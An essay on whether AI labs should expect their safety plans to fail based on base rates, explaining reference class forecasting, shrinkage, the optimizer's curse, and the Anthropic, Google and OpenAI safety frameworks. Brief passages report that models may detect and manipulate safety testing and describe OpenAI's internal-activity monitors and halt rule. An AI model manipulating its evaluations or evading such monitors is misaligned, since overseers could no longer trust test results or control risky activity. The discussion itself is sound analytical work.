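# Outside-view pessimism about one's own AI safety plan

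## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Outside-view pessimism about a safety plan is the view that the plan will probably fail because most comparable efforts failed. A safety plan is what a lab, government or group says it will do to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Someone can hold this view without having found any flaw in the plan, because the view rests entirely on the track record of other people's plans.

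Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a safety plan called the Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy and published an assessment of how the old one had done. The company had built better filters against chemical and biological weapons content to comply with it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a capability threshold would help convince other companies and governments of the danger, but this mostly did not happen.

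In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on existential safety. None got above a D+, and six got an F. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

Suppose the people who run such a lab now look further afield, at other organizations that attempted something comparably hard, and find that most of them failed. They have to decide what follows for their own plan. The pessimist's argument is short:

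1. Most actors in a certain class failed at what they set out to do.
2. I am an actor in that class.
3. So my plan will probably fail.

The class in the first premise is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. The base rate of an outcome is the share of those cases that had it. If 80 of 100 past efforts failed, the base rate of failure is 80%, and by this argument, the new plan has about an 80% chance of failing.

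Philosophers call this kind of step direct inference. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives an example. If 5% of dogs have fleas, then in some circumstances we may infer that Flint, the neighbor's dog, has them with probability 0.05. The inference is defeasible, which means further information can overturn it even if both premises remain true. If Flint is a dachshund, and dachshunds have fleas at a different rate, the rate for dachshunds overrides the rate for dogs. So a lab can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion if it belongs to a narrower class with a better record. Every member of a class differs from the others in many ways, but a difference matters to the forecast only if there is reason to think it is associated with a different rate.

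Choosing a reference class is difficult, and there is no general method that everyone accepts. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency.

### Inside view, outside view and conditional probability

An inside view is a forecast made from the details of the case, such as its steps, its people and the reasons to expect it to work. An outside view is a forecast made from the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, drew the underlying distinction using the example of a new novel's sales. A publisher has information about the case, such as the author, style and plot, and information about the class, which is how novels sell. A lab taking the inside view of its own plan would ask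 whether its filters, security and monitoring will each hold. If it took the outside view, it would set those details aside and count how often similar plans have worked.

Planners strongly favor the inside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the standard example of a curriculum-writing team whose members expected to finish within 30 months but took eight years.

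The phrase "outside view" has since come to mean many other things. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo lists trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of weird-sounding claims among them, and guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. Only the reference-class sense is useful to the pessimist, because the first premise is a claim about a record of counted cases.

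Some people reject the outside view altogether. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is wrong to see AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. That seems right, but the pessimist can agree with it. Past actors also made choices, and the base rate records how those choices turned out. Amodei's point does undermine using one number for everybody. If choices matter a great deal, actors who chose differently had very different odds, and an average over all of them is a poor guide to any one.

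To put this more exactly takes the idea of conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The probability of success S given some feature A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

In an invented record of 100 past efforts, 20 succeeded. Thirty hired outside auditors, and 12 of those succeeded. If we don't know whether an effort had auditors, we estimate its chance of success at 20 / 100 = 0.20. If we know it had auditors, the estimate is 12 / 30 = 0.40, and if we know it had none, the estimate is 8 / 70, or about 0.11.

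None of this shows that the auditors helped. Perhaps being well run leads organizations both to hire auditors and to succeed, in which case a badly run one would gain nothing by hiring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a cleaner example, a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, although the first toss doesn't influence the second.

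### Plan, planner or problem

The pessimist's first premise is that most actors failed, but the conclusion is about a plan. The pessimist still has to explain how the actors' failure supports a conclusion about the plan.

If nine of ten labs that adopted the same safety plan failed, the plan may not work no matter who carries it out. In that case, a new planner learns to avoid this plan but learns little about the alternatives.

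The nine failures may instead be the planners' fault. The sort of actor who picks this plan may be rushed, underfunded or careless, and may fail at most of what it tries. In that case, switching plans will not help a new planner of the same sort, and a planner of a different sort can infer little about its own chances from those failures.

The remaining possibility is that plans fail because of the problem itself, and nothing anyone has tried so far works. If so, a more competent team or a different existing plan probably won't be enough for a new planner to succeed.

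A record of nine failures in ten attempts fits all three readings equally well. To tell them apart, we would need to see different kinds of actors try the same plan, or the same actors try different plans. AI labs provide little evidence of either kind. There are few leading labs, they compete with one another, and according to Anthropic at least three of them use broadly similar frameworks. If every lab with a given plan is also under commercial pressure, studying more such labs will not show whether the plan or the pressure is to blame.

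Real shortfalls usually have a mix of the three causes. In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic put some of the blame on the plan, whose preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It put more on the problem and the surroundings, because governments had moved slowly and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model), which describes the report's strictest security standard as "currently not possible."

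In an earlier review, from October 2024, Anthropic found faults typical of planners. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well be right. Still, an organization explaining its own shortfalls has a motive to blame the problem rather than itself, so an outsider should discount such explanations somewhat.

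In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the goal looks doable for Anthropic, with some operations to fix, if the task mostly requires care and operational excellence, but that things look grim for everyone if the difficulties go well beyond that. Nobody can tell which is the case by looking only at the planner, Anthropic, and not at the problem.

### Newcomb's problem

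The planner reading has the odd consequence that picking a plan is bad news about oneself if the actors who pick it are mostly careless, even if picking it does no harm. Philosophers disagree about whether such news should affect a choice. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced to philosophy.

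A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already made its prediction, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under EDT, one should take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

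Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, ignoring anything the act is only evidence for. Under CDT, one should take both boxes, because the choice can no longer change what they contain and the two always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

### What counts as success

A safety plan succeeds if advanced AI causes no catastrophe during the period the plan covers, and fails otherwise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in December 2026, describes what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low," and counts existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as catastrophic. Low risk is not quite the same as the absence of catastrophe, which is one reason success is so hard to see.

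A bad plan can go many years without a catastrophe by luck. Suppose that one plan leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 1%. The first has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe (0.9 to the fifth power), and the second has a 95% chance. That outcome is therefore only about 1.6 times as probable under the good plan as under the bad one. An observer who started out thinking that either plan was equally likely to be the one in use should still think, after five years without a catastrophe, that there is a nearly 40% chance it is the bad one.

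It is also unclear whose success or failure a track record should measure. Anthropic points out that the overall risk depends on every developer, so a lab could carry out its plan flawlessly and another lab could still cause the catastrophe. Before 2026 the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anyone compiling the record would have to decide which of these goals to score, and the same history could count as a success on one and a failure on the other.

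Labs rely on tests until the final outcome is known, but these have become less informative as models have improved. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with human participants might be more informative, but more powerful models are out by the time the trials finish. In the same month, Anthropic said that its assessments of whether a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research had become more subjective than it would like. It also warns in version 3.4 of the policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, in which case a good result could be due to the manipulation.

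Outside grades have a different weakness. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that seven reviewers assigned the Future of Life Institute's grades, largely from public policies, research and company disclosures, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. An F for existential safety is a judgment that a company has prepared badly, and it would be a mistake to record it as a failed plan. Good news calls for the same caution. Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy, and his evidence is that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. This is evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up commercial gains for safety, but much weaker evidence that its strategy will prevent a catastrophe.

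Labs also rewrite their plans. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company dropped its original pause commitment before its models reached the levels where it expected the safeguards to become unachievable. A commitment that ends this way has neither succeeded nor failed, and the base rate looks worse if we count it as a failure than if we leave it out.

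No lab has finished carrying out a safety plan for advanced AI, so the most natural reference class contains no completed cases. Kahneman and Tversky discussed forecasting problems of this type, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukemia will be found, and thought that experts must rely entirely on the particulars of the case. A pessimist who wants to rely on more than those particulars has to use the track record of some other kind of effort and defend the comparison.

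## How a track record becomes a forecast

A pessimist who judges a new plan by the record of other efforts still has to turn that record into odds for the plan. The standard procedure is reference class forecasting, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in the 1970s to correct experts' overconfidence. Flyvbjerg dates its first practical use to 2004, when the British government adopted it for large transport projects.

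### The curriculum team

Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* traces the idea to his work with the curriculum team that took eight years to finish. He had assembled the team in the 1970s to write a high school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

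Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that had, he couldn't think of any that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how their own team compared, and Fox put it a little below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. He had known about the other teams but had not connected them with his forecast.

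The team carried on anyway. By the time it finished, the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the textbook.

The procedure has four steps, and Fox went through most of them without meaning to:

1. Choose the class. The past cases have to be numerous enough to show a pattern and similar enough to the new one to be worth comparing. Fox chose teams that had written a curriculum from scratch.
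2. Collect the outcomes. This means the whole distribution, including the efforts that people abandoned. If Fox had counted only finished textbooks, he would have missed the 40%.
3. Place the new case in the distribution. Fox put his team slightly below the middle.
4. Adjust for how reliable that placement is. The less a planner's guess can be trusted, the closer the forecast should stay to the class average.

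The choice of reference class can be counterintuitive. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints advice from Dan Lovallo and Kahneman to a manager who wants to build a chemical plant with a new processing technology. Plants of any kind built around a new technology may be a better guide than the obvious class, plants that make the same chemical, because the newness may matter more than the product.

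The chapter also reprints their example of the last step. A film studio guesses that a new film will sell $95 million worth of tickets, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation between the studio's guesses and actual sales is 0.6. The forecast should keep 60% of the gap between the guess and the average, which gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million. The printed answer is $62 million because it mistakenly moves the guess 60% of the way to the average. By that method, a studio whose guesses were always right would have to ignore them and forecast the average.

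Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's forecast was surely a fluke and shouldn't count as evidence for the method. Fox was also working from memory, and nobody asked him how many of the finished textbooks had been used. If unused textbooks counted as failures, the failure rate might have been well above 40%.

### Evidence that planners are too optimistic

The best-known experiments are about small personal tasks. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes one in which the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for a realistic estimate of when they would finish their honors theses. The researchers asked toward the end of the year, when the students should have known fairly well how much work remained. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished late. Psychologists call this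 error the planning fallacy and have also found it in holiday shopping and tax returns.

People also misjudge how they compare with others. Flyvbjerg reports an experiment in which new college students rated how well they would do compared with their peers. On average, they expected to do better than 84% of them, which is impossible for a whole group. The experimenters asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores first, and that group's average rating was 20% lower. Both groups had known the scores, but the second group's rating was still too high.

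In a 1999 experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, players decided whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared a prize and the rest lost money. The ranking depended sometimes on chance and sometimes on skill. More players entered when skill counted, and the increase was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. They seem to have considered their own ability but overlooked that the other volunteers had also signed up because they thought they were good. A lab that expects to beat the base rate because its staff are exceptionally talented could be making the same mistake if the failed efforts also had exceptionally talented staff.

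One vivid case can outweigh a base rate even when people have been told the base rate. *The outside view* describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan, who told participants how often a treatment for an invented disease worked and added a story about one patient. Only 39% of participants chose a treatment with a 90% success rate when the story described a failure, while 78% chose a treatment with a 30% success rate when the story described a success.

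None of these people were professional planners with a large budget. The main evidence about such planners comes from *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005), which compared forecasts for a set of transport projects with what happened. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors varied from project to project.

| Forecast | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation |
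|---|---|---|---|
| Rail construction cost | 58 | 44.7% over | 38.4 |
| Bridge and tunnel construction cost | 33 | 33.8% over | 62.4 |
| Road construction cost | 167 | 20.4% over | 29.9 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | 51.4% under | 28.1 |
| Road traffic | 183 | 9.5% over | 44.3 |

Nine out of ten projects cost more than planned, and cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years that the data cover.

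Suppose a planner has budgeted $1 billion for a railway. Adding the average overrun for the reference class gives a forecast of about $1.45 billion, with a one-standard-deviation range of about $1.06 billion to $1.83 billion. This adjustment corrects for optimism, but most of the uncertainty about the individual project remains.

Estimates are even less reliable for new technology. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo cite a RAND study of 44 first-of-their-kind chemical plants built by companies such as 3M and DuPont. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates. A year after opening, about half were producing less than 75% of their intended output, and a quarter less than 50%. These were competent companies working in their own field. The result also suggests that unfamiliar projects can form a useful reference class if unfamiliarity is what defines the class.

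### Evidence that the method works

The transport figures show how badly ordinary forecasts do. They are only indirect evidence that reference class forecasts do better, because according to Flyvbjerg, none of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues reviewed used that method. Rail planners erred in the same direction for decades, so raising their estimates by the average overrun on earlier projects would have made the estimates more accurate on the whole. The same adjustment would have done little for road traffic forecasts, which were too high about as often as they were too low.

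Theising (2024) ran a more direct test in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, using records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. To forecast one firm's sales growth, the method finds earlier firms that resembled it and uses the distribution of their later growth as the forecast. Theising then compared the forecasts with real outcomes. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of firms should end up in the lowest tenth of their forecast distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. Past sales growth and past changes in profit margins worked well for picking similar firms. Condensing a larger set of financial measures into a few improved the results by a further 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

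A forecaster with thousands of cases can test which kinds of similarity matter, but one with a dozen has to rely on judgment.

*The outside view* cites private equity research by Lovallo and colleagues (2012) in which a class of similar investments gave better predictions than a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly describes a related exercise in which a group of investors expected a median return of about 50% on a current investment, then found that the most similar investments had earned less than half that. Without the investment's final return, we can't tell which figure was closer.

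The questions in forecasting tournaments, which score people on the probabilities they give to world events, are closer to the pessimist's. Theising cites two studies of these tournaments, by Chang and colleagues (2016) and Karvetski and colleagues (2021), as evidence that base rates improve forecasts. Chang and colleagues gave some forecasters less than an hour of training, including advice to look for comparison classes, and those forecasters' scores improved by 6% to 11%. The training covered other things too, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues found that the best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often when explaining their answers. The classes may have helped them, or they may have done well because of other good habits.

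I think the evidence that planners are too optimistic is much stronger than the evidence on how much a reference class improves their forecasts.

### Shrinkage

The last step of the procedure has a formula. Suppose that each plan in a class has a true merit, that these merits vary around a class mean, and that anyone who estimates a plan's merit makes a random error. The best corrected estimate is

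corrected estimate = class mean + [class variance / (class variance + error variance)] × (own estimate − class mean).

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The fraction in brackets is the weight to give the planner's own estimate, and it lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate is nearly free of error, the weight is close to 1 and the class mean hardly affects the forecast. If the estimate is mostly noise, the weight is close to 0 and the planner should expect the class mean. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it shrinks the gap between the estimate and the mean.

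If a class of plans has a mean merit of 20 points and a standard deviation of 10, a reviewer whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 should give her own estimate a weight of 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31. If she could cut her errors to a standard deviation of 5, the weight would rise to 100 / 125, or 0.8. Someone who takes the outside view can therefore still use detailed knowledge of a plan, giving it more weight the more accurate her estimates have been.

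The film studio's 0.6 is a correlation, while the weight in this formula is a squared correlation. They differ because the studio had placed its film on the scale of actual ticket sales, whereas a raw estimate still contains its error and so tends to lie further from the mean.

The formula corrects only for random error. If reviewers also score plans 10 points too high on average, a forecaster has to subtract those 10 points before shrinking what remains. The formula also assumes that the new plan belongs to the reference class, which arithmetic can't check and which is the assumption most likely to fail.

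### The optimizer's curse

Planners usually compare several plans and choose the one that looks best. The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be one where the error happened to be favorable, so the chosen plan will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if the planners have no bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options whose true value is exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with errors of standard deviation 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect 0.85 and get 0. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2 standard deviations, according to the paper.

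The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and published a correction with new figures for three options. The gaps and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
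| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper originally gave too low a figure, 0.22, for the disappointment at a gap of 1, so the curse is more persistent than the paper's readers would have thought.

Now suppose a lab scores ten plans from the class above, with a mean merit of 20, a standard deviation of 10 and estimation errors of standard deviation 15. The scores vary more than the true merits because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is the square root of 100 + 225, or about 18. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about

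20 + 1.54 × 18 ≈ 48.

Shrinking it gives

20 + 0.31 × (48 − 20) ≈ 28.5.

The lab thinks its chosen plan is worth 48, but on average the plan is actually worth between 28 and 29. Comparing the plans was still worthwhile, since one picked at random would be worth 20 on average. But the best of the ten is actually worth about 35 on average, and the lab will often have passed it over.

Shrinkage lowers expectations without changing the order of the plans when every score is equally noisy, but it can change the order when the noise differs. If an eleventh plan scores only 40, but the lab has tested it so thoroughly that the error has a standard deviation of 5, its corrected value is 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, well above that of the plan that scored 48. The lab should therefore often prefer a thoroughly tested plan to a more exciting one that nobody has examined closely.

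One reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction just replaces one set of estimates with another that also rests on assumptions. I think this objection is correct but incomplete. The corrected value depends on a class mean and variance that someone has to estimate, and if a lab is too optimistic about the class, the corrected value will be too high.

The curse also bears on why large projects go over budget. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg argues that the projects that look best on paper overrun most, and he puts much of the blame on promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. He rejects honest technical error as the cause partly because such errors should average out to around zero. He also doubts that optimism alone explains the overruns, since the profession should have learned from its mistakes over several decades.

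The argument about averages has a gap, however. Honest errors would average out across all proposed projects, but governments mostly build the ones with attractive estimates, which are disproportionately those whose errors made them look better. Some overrun would therefore appear even if every promoter were honest. It is unclear how much of the 44.7% overrun for rail this selection could explain, and there is plenty of other evidence of political pressure. In either case, an outsider should treat a promoter's estimate as too optimistic, and a planner who knows she has been honest can't conclude that her own estimate needs no correction.

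### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and they often have different base rates. Theising traces the problem to the logician John Venn, who considered a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. His life expectancy looks quite different depending on whether we class him with fifty-year-old Englishmen or with consumptives. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who introduced the term "reference class" in 1949, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

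This advice often fails to pick out a single class. In the invented record of 100 past efforts, 12 of the 30 with outside auditors succeeded. Suppose that 40 of the 100 were short of money, and only 4 of those succeeded. If a new effort has auditors and is short of money, its chance of success is 40% based on the first class and 10% based on the second. We could use only the efforts that had both features, but if there were just three and one succeeded, the resulting 33% estimate would depend on a single success.

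The trade-off between similarity and number of cases is severe for small classes. McKinsey's *Beating the odds in market entry* recommends a class of at least five similar decisions, and Theising requires at least 20. Five cases would all fail 77% of the time if the true success rate were 5%, and 17% of the time if it were 30%, so five failures are some evidence for the lower rate but far from conclusive. Twenty failures would almost rule out a rate of 30%, but finding 20 cases may mean including some that have little in common with the new one.

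Hájek's partial solution is to treat probability as always relative to a description. A plan has one probability of success given that it has auditors and another given that it is short of money, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask which is the real one. He concedes that this doesn't help someone who needs to know which probability to act on.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, reaches a similar view on practical grounds. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might have put her in a different category and given another number. According to Höltgen, calibration makes such numbers useful, meaning that the probabilities given to a set of events add up to the number that occur. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of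 ten projects a 20% chance of success, two will succeed, though the forecaster won't know in advance which two. That is very helpful to a funder with ten projects. A lab with one plan can also use the 20%, but it has no other projects to even out its luck.

Computer scientists have tried to make predictions that fit many reference classes at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that two models can pass every standard test of accuracy and bias and still give very different predictions. It recommends multicalibration, which requires a model's predictions to match the observed frequencies in each of many overlapping classes. In the invented record, a model would have to be right on average about efforts with auditors, efforts short of money and every other group on the list. This requirement narrows the choice of model a great deal when there are millions of cases,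 but not much when there are only 100.

### Whether the method reaches unprecedented cases

Flyvbjerg recommends the method most strongly for projects that are new to the organization but use familiar technology. He accepts that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is new, and that a forecast built on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Both problems may well apply to advanced AI.

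The economist Robin Hanson would still use an outside view. Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes his argument that new theories and categories are far too easy to invent, and that the only way to find the good ones is to test them on matters we know well. Hanson thinks we should use only those that pass when we turn to matters we know little about. He has applied this to AI by treating the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and then industry as the reference class for a future jump.

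Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, disagrees. He grants that the outside view works better on problems drawn from "a barrel of causally similar problems," where people are too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. But he thinks it fails on "new things under the Sun," where the underlying causes have changed, because people will only end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. For such problems he recommends a weak inside view. The forecaster thinks through the causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

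Yudkowsky's other complaint is that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. Muehlhauser calls this "reference class tennis." Hanson replied that he never claimed there was one true analogy. He prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems. That would rule out a class newly invented to win an argument, but it wouldn't decide between two that meet this standard.

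Yudkowsky also finds the answers too precise. He objects to a forecast that the economy's next mode of growth will double output in between a month and a year. He has a good point, because a class with only two or three members can't support a range that narrow.

Muehlhauser's own example of an inside view beating an outside one is processor speed. It had risen steadily for decades, so a forecaster relying only on the record would have expected it to keep rising, but it stalled around 2004 because of heat and power consumption, as one might have expected from the physics. A researcher who reviewed the industry's forecasts for Muehlhauser reported a less clear-cut picture in the comments. The industry had identified the obstacles well in advance and predicted quite accurately when they would become serious. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that speeds would actually stall,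 and the industry's projections from 2001 to 2005 were far too high, although it described them as targets. Engineers understood the causes well enough to know where the trouble would come from, but they still expected to get past it, rather like the curriculum team.

I think Yudkowsky is right about the limits of the method, but his alternative is weaker than he suggests. A planner with a new kind of problem has few good precedents, but she is also reasoning about causes that nobody has seen at work, and I expect an inside view to be least reliable there. When both kinds of evidence are poor, the sensible response is a wide range of uncertainty rather than a confident forecast from whichever method she prefers.

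### Combining classes

Muehlhauser suggests using many classes, weighted by how relevant each seems, and then adjusting the result if there is strong specific information. Suppose that three classes give success rates of 5%, 20% and 40%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the combined estimate is

0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 16.5%.

Reversing the weights gives 27%. Combining classes makes the answer less dependent on any single choice, and both results fall between the 5% and 40% that the tennis players might have insisted on. But the weights depend on judgment, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose them to favor it. Two classes that contain mostly the same cases also shouldn't count as independent sources.

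A reference class also shouldn't get weight just because it is available. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim complains that people keep using classes that work poorly because they can't find a better one, as though calling something a "reference class" were evidence that the prediction is correct. If all the available classes are poor, combining them will give a poor estimate that misleadingly looks thorough.

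### The dispute over the term

Muehlhauser also proposed that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view," as a reminder that there are others. Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term altogether. He had once urged people to use the outside view much more, because of research on forecasting. He later came to think that the success of reference classes in experiments was leading people to trust other habits that lacked such support, such as dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He thinks most of these habits are fine in the right context, but he wants people to name the one they are using so that others can ask whether it suits the problem.

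One respondent called this a roundabout solution. If people give outside views too much weight, it would be simpler to tell them so. The respondent also thought that most intellectuals still give outside views too little weight, and that giving them more takes some discipline. Kokotajlo answered that the research shows this at most for reference classes, not for everything else that people now call an outside view.

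Yudkowsky worried that the proposal would change nothing, because people would keep the same habits and call them "reference class forecasting." They would pick the class that gave the answer they wanted and accuse anyone who disagreed of relying on an inside view. To prevent this, he offered a test. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should call it that. He said that in the experiments where the outside view did well, the new case was of the same kind as the old ones, like this year's holiday shopping and last year's.

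Another respondent doubted that the line between a class and an analogy is so sharp. Even the forecast about shopping assumes that this year will be like the previous ten, and someone has to decide whether to count ten years or twenty, so the difference would be one of degree. Fox's curriculum teams easily pass Yudkowsky's test, but Hanson's two jumps in growth probably fail it, because the moves to farming and to industry both relied on human workers and a jump driven by AI might not.

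## Which track records bear on a lab's safety plan

A forecaster has to know what a lab plans to do to find past efforts that resemble its safety plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published their plans, which follow much the same routine. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities, decide in advance which levels of ability would be alarming, and add safeguards when a model reaches one of those levels.

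### What the labs plan to do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The other three concern new types of weapon, sabotage by models with wide access to sensitive systems, and models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers or help double the pace of AI progress.

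The gap between Anthropic's own promises and its recommendations for the whole industry is widest for models that automate research. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should be able to make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. The company itself promises security research, thorough logs of its AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

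Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels and two lower ones for less severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold just below each critical level to give its staff time to respond. When a model reaches a critical level, they judge the remaining risk using a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google requires adequate security for the model's weights at that point, but it requires its other safeguards only for using the model, not for developing it further.

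OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

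In August 2026 OpenAI needed an answer, because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards the company had begun to add by then. The company isolated the environments where models run code and installed detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't rule one out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also promised to extend the framework.

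All three companies also take their rivals into account. When Google judges the risk of releasing a model, it considers what other public models can already do and how well their developers have protected them. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay its own work only under conditions that depend on what its competitors are doing.

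At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent. A review of Google's plan, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower thresholds but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

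AI companies' safety policies resemble one another because they draw on the same idea, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published such a policy.

### Safety promises under competition

Labs' safety plans are largely voluntary, and a company could lose revenue or its lead by sticking to one. The closest track record is therefore how AI companies have treated earlier promises of the same kind. How often they have kept those promises depends heavily on what counts as keeping one.

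Labs have almost never kept their pledges to pause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. In its key findings, the institute named no company that had kept such a pledge intact.

Anthropic attributes its own change to what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

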